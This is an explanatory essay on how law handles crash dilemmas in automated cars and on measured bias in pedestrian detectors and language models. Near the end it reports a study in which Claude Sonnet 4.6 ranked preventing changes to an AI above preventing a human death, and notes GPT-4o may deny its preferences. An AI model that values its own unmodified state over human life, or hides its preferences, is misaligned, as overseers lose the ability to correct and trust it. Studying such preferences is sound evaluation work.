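Whether the judgment applies to cars is disputed. The court considered a decision to kill particular people who were almost certain to die as a result, whereas a programmer writes a general rule for strangers and compares probabilities. Kirchmair therefore thinks the aircraft case is a misleading model for cars. Everyone who uses the roads shares their dangers, and a preference for the larger group, adopted in advance, is closer to a statistical decision than to a targeted killing.

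Kirchmair also cites the European Court of Human Rights, which accepted the use of a potentially lethal gas to end a siege in a Moscow theatre. The gas endangered the hostages, but they had a real chance of surviving, and Kirchmair concedes that the operation was also meant to save them. The gas is therefore more like the medical robot's drug, which improves each patient's own prospects, than like a car that swerves at a bystander.

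Across a large fleet, deaths under such a rule are practically certain, so the main remaining difference is that nobody knows who the victims will be. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

The commission also distinguished unlawful acts from culpable ones. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others in an emergency acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. Courts decide culpability afterwards, considering the driver's circumstances. Because this excuse is for people who had only a moment to react, it gives little support to a programmer who had months to decide.

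### The German act of 2021

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021. It added rules to the Road Traffic Act for cars that drive themselves, without a driver, in areas the authorities have approved. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system that:

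- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- considers the importance of different legal interests if harm to one or another is unavoidable, and gives human life the highest priority;
- does not add any weighting by personal characteristics if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The act does not list the characteristics, but they presumably include age and sex. Running a red light is conduct, not obviously a characteristic, so a car could apparently give less weight to someone who had caused the danger. Parliament also left out much of Rule 9. Kirchmair points out that the act contains neither a general ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to protect as many people as possible. Reading the duty to reduce harm as a duty to minimise deaths would infer a lot from a general phrase, given that the commission itself could not agree.

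Under a government ordinance of June 2022, if a self-driving car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give those people's protection lower priority. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule". A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. Berkey wanted this kind of legal requirement. It would exclude any setting of the ethical knob described earlier that gave a passenger's life more weight than a stranger's.

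The ordinance does not protect passengers in the same way. A car that gave its passenger's life a weight of 0.1 and a stranger's a weight of 0.9 would accept the passenger's certain death to remove a 12 per cent risk to the stranger. This weighting would not break the Mercedes rule, though it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce harm.

It is less clear whether the ban on personal characteristics covers everyday driving. The German text refers to *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, which does not require a collision. Almost every manoeuvre endangers somebody slightly, so a broad reading would include the choice of lane position. But Germany's road traffic code requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help. The 2021 act requires driverless cars to follow the rules for drivers. A driverless car therefore has to take age into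 account in ordinary traffic, which suggests the ban applies only when a serious conflict is unavoidable.

This difference is reasonable because slowing down for a child usually delays other people only a little, whereas steering away from a child in a dilemma may kill someone else. The difficulty is that the boundary between the two situations is blurred.

### The European Union's approval rules

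Regulation 2022/1426 of August 2022 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles throughout the European Union. Under the clauses Kirchmair quotes, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable. It also must not prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting people outside it. Under another clause, the strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions "should" take account of road users' vulnerability.

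The clause on vulnerability can conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. A cyclist is vulnerable because no vehicle body protects her, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is especially vulnerable because of his age. A car that considers only the type of road user, as the Munich planner does, can satisfy both clauses. If it estimates each person's frailty, age affects the decision. The German commission's ban on distinctions by physical constitution would exclude such estimates, whereas the quoted EU clauses neither clearly forbid nor clearly permit them.

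The regulation requires cars to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users". Kirchmair notes that, depending on interpretation, this may or may not include steering at a smaller group to save a larger one.

These clauses apply to critical traffic scenarios, such as an imminent collision, so they don't govern how much room a car ordinarily leaves a cyclist. The EU's 2020 expert group went further and recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. That recommendation isn't binding, and it could require more than giving everyone equal weight, since minimising expected deaths may still leave vulnerable people at higher risk. The group declined to prescribe solutions for every dilemma and wanted the public to take part in finding them.

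The regulation covers few cars so far, because the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles lets manufacturers register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission had intended to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting the limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which cars move very slowly around parking areas. It did not change the clauses on human life. In May 2026, Germany amended its own act to accept vehicles with this EU approval as well as those with a German permit.

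| | Personal characteristics | Number of people | Fault | Passengers and people outside | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules, 2017 (not binding) | Excluded | No offsetting, but reducing injuries may be justifiable | No rule, but protects the uninvolved | Passengers need not sacrifice themselves or be saved at the expense of the uninvolved | As little risk as possible to vulnerable road users |
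| German act, 2021, and ordinance, 2022 | Excluded | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Passengers may not come first | Probably outside the ban on characteristics |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Excluded | Unclear | No explicit rule | Passengers may not come first | Outside these clauses |

### When a car may swerve

United Nations Regulation 157 comes closer to giving cars a decision rule. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but may ask a human to take over. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, lists the regulation's three conditions for swerving to avoid a collision. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

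A car under these conditions may not swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five. It has to brake, even if it will still hit the five. If "at least as safe" applies to each person separately, the car may swerve only when this makes nobody worse off, so it can never transfer risk from one person to another. This protects bystanders without any judgment about who they are, but it can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose braking leaves a pedestrian with a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving would save her but give another driver a 1 per cent chance of dying. The car would have to brake, which results in 0.89 more expected deaths than swerving.

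Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in every crash scenario until they can predict the effects of swerving more reliably. Other people may react unexpectedly, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something its sensors missed. Hölzer thinks the German act also supports this default, because swerving can't be shown to reduce harm unless the outcome is sufficiently foreseeable. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though the article expresses personal views. A braking default would spare manufacturers some awkward decisions, but the argument from uncertainty is good for present systems. It would weaken as their predictions improved.

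The UN's vehicle standards forum has since approved rules for fully autonomous vehicles. They were adopted on 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One instrument, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185, covers the approval of vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. A parallel global technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, to test on computers, tracks and public roads, and to monitor vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also document a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.

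A safety case has to cover ordinary driving as well as emergencies. It can show that a system is safe enough overall without showing that the system divides the remaining risk fairly. For example, a fleet might crash far less often than human drivers while cyclists bear a larger share of the harm.

### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Britain improves. These aims cover everyday driving, but they concern the overall level of safety rather than how risk is shared, so fewer passenger deaths could outweigh a small increase in pedestrian deaths.

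China issued ethics guidance on driving automation in 2025, but manufacturers will have to follow a separate mandatory national standard. By June 2026, officials had finished drafting the standard and it was going through approval, 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. It sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation, introduces standardised test scenarios and strengthens user training. It builds on the global technical regulation for automated driving systems, whose core contents China took the lead in drafting, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

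Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in the United States as of 2023. Arizona's 2021 law, which is typical, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails. This means reducing the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. The law does not specify whose risk matters most if the car cannot reduce everyone's.

### Whether a manufacturer could show compliance

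A German manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and make a binding declaration to the federal vehicle authority that its car meets the requirements of section 1e. If a planner uses written formulas, an inspector can check that age and sex are not among the inputs. The check is harder with a neural network that learned from driving data, because it may respond to a person's height or clothing even if nobody labelled those features.

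An inspector could test for anonymity by changing one person's characteristic in a simulated scene while keeping all the risks the same. The car's choice should not change. This test works well for sex or social status but less well for age, because replacing an adult with a child usually changes the likely injuries too.

A similar test could check whether a car favours its passengers. Given manoeuvres A and B from the earlier example, a planner that weights everyone equally chooses A, which puts the passenger at no risk and the pedestrian at 9 per 100,000. A planner that gives the passenger five times the weight also chooses A, so this choice doesn't show whether the car favours its passenger. The inspector can swap the passenger's and the pedestrian's risks and run the test again.

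| Swapped risks: passenger, cyclist, pedestrian | Cost with equal weights | Cost if the passenger counts five times |
|---|---|---|
| A: 9, 1, 0 | **10** | 46 |
| B: 5, 4, 3 | 12 | **32** |

The equal planner still chooses A, but the biased one switches to B to protect its passenger. This test detects only a passenger weight above 1.5, so the inspector would need many such pairs to find a smaller bias. The example uses everyday risks to keep the arithmetic simple, but a test of the Mercedes rule would need scenarios in which someone's life is in serious danger.

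German law, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires an autonomous car's keeper to store data when there is an accident, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. The 13 listed kinds of data include the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not the paths the car rejected or the risks it estimated for each person. Someone injured in a crash can demand the data to support a legal claim, but may not be able to prove from it that the car put its passenger first.

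Compliance is also hard to judge because the legal terms do not translate directly into code. "Reduce harm" could mean fewer deaths, fewer injuries or a lower risk for the most endangered person. As the law stands, two manufacturers could therefore follow every rule and still program their cars to make opposite choices. Kirchmair argues that regulations for machines must be much more precise than those for people and must include numbers.

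The 2017 commission expected liability to follow the ordinary standard for safety equipment. If a faulty airbag kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. That standard is fairly clear for an airbag, which should protect the person in front of it, but applying it to a planner that trades one person's safety against another's requires an answer to the question the act leaves open.

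Hölzer adds that current cars can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and sometimes miscount people. The ban on personal characteristics therefore mostly prevents future abuses. A duty to save the larger group would be harder to meet, because the car would have to count people correctly. A ban on weighting also does not cover a car that fails to detect some people, and detectors may miss some groups more often than others.

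### Whether the law should settle the numbers

Kirchmair mainly criticises the German act for having no rule for choosing between a larger and a smaller group. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and Kirchmair argues that they cannot leave such decisions to carmakers. This duty may favour protecting the larger group, even if someone in the smaller group is almost certain to die. Iris Eisenberger, an Austrian legal scholar whom Kirchmair cites, argues, by contrast, that an algorithm that minimises deaths would violate human dignity. Kirchmair accepts that Article 2 arguably neither requires nor prohibits counting lives, and that probably only a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights could settle the matter.

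Two of Kirchmair's supporting arguments are weak. The first is that the law already takes numbers into account, since it punishes genocide differently from murder. But genocide is distinguished by the intent to destroy a group, not by the number of victims. The second is that the laws of war can permit an attack that kills civilians if their number is proportionate to the military advantage. This shows that numbers can limit killing in war, not that they can justify it in peacetime.

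The argument about responsibility is better. If a statute required cars to protect the larger group, the state would share responsibility for deaths in the smaller one, and if it prohibited this, the state would share responsibility for the additional deaths in the larger group. The problem remains if there is no rule, because manufacturers must still program their cars to do something.

A legislature that cannot agree on a rule could still require manufacturers to disclose theirs. The 2017 commission wanted guidance on programming to be public, as transparent as possible and subject to independent review. The German act requires manufacturers to give the vehicle authority a declaration and include it in the operating manual. The declaration only has to confirm that the car meets the legal requirements, so a manufacturer can make it without revealing whether its cars would hit one person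 to save three.

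## Unequal treatment measured in detectors and language models

A car whose software gives everyone equal weight can still treat people unequally, because it acts on estimated risks, which may differ from the true ones. In an invented example, a car is passing between Ann on its left and Bob on its right, and each faces a true risk of death of 4 in 100,000. The car registers 95 per cent of Ann's risk but 80 per cent of Bob's, perhaps because Bob is wearing dark clothes, so it estimates 3.8 in 100,000 for Ann and 3.2 in 100,000 for Bob. The table shows what happens if moving sideways shifts one unit of risk from one person to the other.

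| Path | True risks: Ann, Bob | True total | Estimated risks: Ann, Bob | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to Ann | 5, 3 | 8 | 4.75, 2.40 | 7.15 |
| Middle | 4, 4 | 8 | 3.80, 3.20 | 7.00 |
| Closer to Bob | 3, 5 | 8 | 2.85, 4.00 | **6.85** |

The true total is the same on all three paths, but a planner that minimises estimated total risk moves closer to Bob, the person it sees less well. A maximin or equality rule would also move closer to him, but not as far, stopping when the two estimates matched, with Ann's true risk at about 3.7 and Bob's at about 4.3. The total rule would also accept a higher true total. Bob's risk effectively counts for 84 per cent of Ann's, so the car would add up to 1.19 units to his risk to take one unit off hers.

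The car fails the test of anonymity because it would steer to the other side if Ann and Bob swapped places. Yet an inspector who read the cost function would find no bias in it.

The 80 per cent figure could also be an average. Suppose the car detects Ann 95 per cent of the time and Bob 80 per cent of the time, independently, and estimates the risk correctly whenever it detects someone. It then detects both of them 76 per cent of the time, only Ann 19 per cent of the time, and only Bob 4 per cent of the time. When it detects only Ann, Bob has no weight in the planner's calculation, so the car may leave him no room.

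### Whom pedestrian detectors miss

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in camera images. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight publicly available detectors on four sets of street images: CityPersons, EuroCity-Day, EuroCity-Night and BDD100k. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as adult or child and as male or female, leaving out people who were very small in the image or mostly hidden. BDD100k already had labels for light and dark skin. The table gives the average share of people the detectors missed, using figures from the final version of the study.

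| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The night sample included only about 70 children, but the gap by day was also more than 20 percentage points. The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day but missed women more often at night, and the night difference was statistically significant for six of the eight. Rain raised the miss rate for every group without changing the gaps much.

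The result for skin tone changed between versions of the paper. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 per cent more often, which explains its title. The final version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found that detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by an average of 0.4 points, and the difference was significant for three of the four general-purpose detectors. Only one dataset had skin-tone labels, and it included 789 dark-skinned people. An earlier study found that detectors were 2.8 per cent less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence on skin tone is therefore mixed, while the evidence on age is much more consistent.

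The averages also combine very different detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 5 per cent of adults and 27 per cent of children, while PRNet missed 45 and 61 per cent. The important measure for a planner is how much of each person's risk it registers. If the planner ignored everyone the detector missed, a child's risk would count for about 77 per cent of an adult's with Cascade R-CNN and 70 per cent with PRNet. PRNet is more biased by this measure, even though Cascade R-CNN has the larger ratio between its miss rates, having missed children five times as often as adults.

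Those percentages are for a single image. A moving car takes many images of the same child and may also have radar or laser sensors, so the real shortfall is probably smaller. It would shrink less if the detector kept missing the same child for the same reason.

Li and colleagues suspect that detectors do worse on children than on adults because children take up less of the image and small objects are harder to detect. The gap persisted when the researchers cut the number of adults in the test to a fifth, so it did not result from testing so many more adults than children. But they did not compare children with adults who looked equally small, so they cannot say how much of the gap is due to size. If most of it is, sharper cameras might help children more than adding pictures of children to the training data would.

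In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested for bias by posture instead of age, sex or skin tone. They ran eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side and people standing with their legs together. They also did worse when something hid a person's legs or hips than when it hid the head or upper body. The bias against side views is worrying because people crossing in front of a car usually appear in profile.

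Cascade R-CNN again missed the fewest people and also had the smallest biases, so accuracy and fairness need not conflict. Its miss rate rose from 1.2 per cent with no minimum confidence for detections to 10.8 per cent with a minimum of 0.75, and the disadvantage of having hidden ankles grew too. A programmer who raises the minimum to avoid braking for shadows therefore also changes how the car divides risk between people in plain view and people behind parked cars.

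### Whether cars on the road use these detectors

There is no public evidence that any car on sale uses these detectors in the form the researchers tested. Carmakers do not publish the details of their detection software. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argues in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" their software has the same problems. Li and colleagues, who tested one detector from the YOLO family, add that Apollo, a Chinese driving platform, uses detectors from that family.

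This makes it plausible that deployed cars also detect children less reliably, especially if size is the cause. It does not show how large the gap is, since a manufacturer may have retrained the software on its own data and added other sensors. A regulator could measure the gap by requiring manufacturers to report miss rates by age and lighting.

### Language models that decide whether to stop

Some developers want cars to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because these models have broad knowledge of how people behave in traffic. *AutoTrust* (2024) asked language models that also accept images questions about street scenes, such as what a cyclist was doing. Most of the models were about equally accurate for men and women, and a few were slightly less accurate for men.

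A model that detects all pedestrians equally well may still decide differently depending on who is crossing. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,157 text descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They made copies that differed only in how they described the pedestrian, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

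Qwen-3's responses varied the most between pedestrians. It stopped in 92 per cent of scenes when the text described the pedestrian's gender as unclear or omitted it, but in only 61 per cent when the pedestrian was a woman. It stopped for a "paralysed" pedestrian 10 per cent of the time. The other three models nearly always stopped, and their rates differed only slightly between groups. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 per cent of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6 per cent of those with any other disability, while GPT-4o's stopping rate varied by about half a percentage point with the pedestrian's religion.

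The result for paralysis is hard to interpret, because a scenario in which a paralysed person starts to walk across the road makes little sense, and a model might predict that the person will not move. This explanation does not apply to differences by sex or religion.

Yoldas and colleagues could not make photographs that were identical except for the person shown, so they tested models that accept images only on scenes in which the model itself judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and the car needed to stop. They then asked the model whether the car should stop and, separately, what the pedestrian looked like. Qwen-2.5-VL answered yes to stopping for 7 per cent of the people it classified as having fair white skin and for none of those it classified as having dark skin. The photographs also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the text test. Both figures are low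 even though the model had already judged that the car needed to stop, which suggests a more basic problem. GPT-4o refused to guess anyone's ethnicity or gender, a safeguard that also prevented the researchers from testing it for bias.

Apart from GPT-4o, these were small models that could plausibly run inside a car, but none was driving a car. As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest removing personal descriptions before the model decides. This takes some care when one model describes the scene to another. The model that wrote the original descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times unprompted, and the researchers had to delete those mentions by hand.

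*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) gave chatbots the same kind of crash dilemma as the Moral Machine website, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended the method to many more models. Both experiments share the website's weakness of forcing a choice of victim. The question about stopping avoids that weakness, because a model can treat everyone equally by always stopping.

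### How many lives a model would trade

Language models increasingly carry out tasks and make decisions on their own, so their preferences between people could matter outside driving as well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how many lives from one group a model would trade for one life from another.

They describe two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country and a different number in another, and ask which the model prefers. The model must answer "A" or "B". They usually repeat each question ten times, and they ask it with the outcomes in both orders. This gives the probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y*. They then look for a set of scores that explains all the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the scores should satisfy:

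*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability. It gives one-half when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as *x* pulls ahead. Next, the researchers fit a curve for each country that relates utility to the number of lives *N*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. If both countries have the same *a*, it equals *e* raised to the power of (difference in *b*)/*a*.

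By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. A forum post, *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, lists the full order by nationality, from highest to lowest: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It puts one Nigerian life at roughly 20 American ones.

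GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the same post describes a pseudonymous blogger's test of newer models, in which only Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes about equally. A dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, which builds on the exchange-rate method, now compares how GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek value different countries.

The exchange rate depends on both how strongly the model prefers one country (the difference in *b*) and how much it responds to the number of people saved (*a*). Suppose that the difference in *b* between two countries is 0.69 and every σ is 1. In a choice between one life in each country, the model picks the favoured country about 69 per cent of the time. The exchange rate is two to one if *a* is 1 and ten to one if *a* is 0.3, although the model's choices between equal numbers are the same in both cases. A rate of ten to one could therefore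 reflect a strong preference between nationalities, or a mild one combined with a weak response to numbers. Both would be faults in a dispatcher, but only the first is mainly about nationality.

### Objections to the exchange rates

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option. People in experiments showed a similar change when they could choose to treat two groups equally.

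This doesn't prove that the preferences were an illusion. Mazeika and colleagues' method can register indifference, since a model with no preference can pick each outcome half the time. When unsure, however, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns this habit into an even split, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores then predicted other choices better. GPT-4o's answers about nationality did not split evenly, so it did lean towards some countries when it had to choose.

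A model might also give a neutral answer only because it has learned to, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly. A better test would keep the neutral option and vary the number of people on each side. A model that values people equally should be neutral between saving one American and saving one Japanese person, but should save two Americans over one Japanese person.

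The wording may affect the answers too. Mazeika and colleagues give the model two observations and ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. News that doctors saved ten people in a poor country might imply something about its hospitals, so a model could prefer that news without valuing those ten people more. The rankings stayed much the same across seven languages, other phrasings, typing errors and different labels for the options, but the model could still have misunderstood every version in the same way.

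Changing the task affects models' choices more than changing the phrasing does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, but the finer comparisons did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

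These ratios compare utilities, not numbers of lives, so they can't be used to correct the ten-to-one figure. They do suggest that a rate measured in a bare questionnaire may not apply when the same model is dispatching ambulances, so an evaluator would have to measure it on that task.

### From stated choices to behaviour

Even a stable ranking might have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured how seven models ranked outcomes, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Other models judged the work without knowing the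 prize.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful prize, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The models did no better work when it would save the lives they had ranked highest. An appeal for effort improved their work, so they were able to do better, and a harmful prize made it worse, so the purpose of the work could affect its quality. This is good evidence against the fear that a model secretly works harder to benefit the nationalities it favours.

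This is less reassuring for a system that allocates help, because a dispatcher chooses between people directly, which is closer to answering "A" or "B" than to writing a better essay. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when the largest models answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Anyone planning to use a language model for dispatch could adapt the pedestrian test by giving the model pairs of emergency calls that differ only in the caller's nationality or religion and checking whether it sends the ambulance to a different address.
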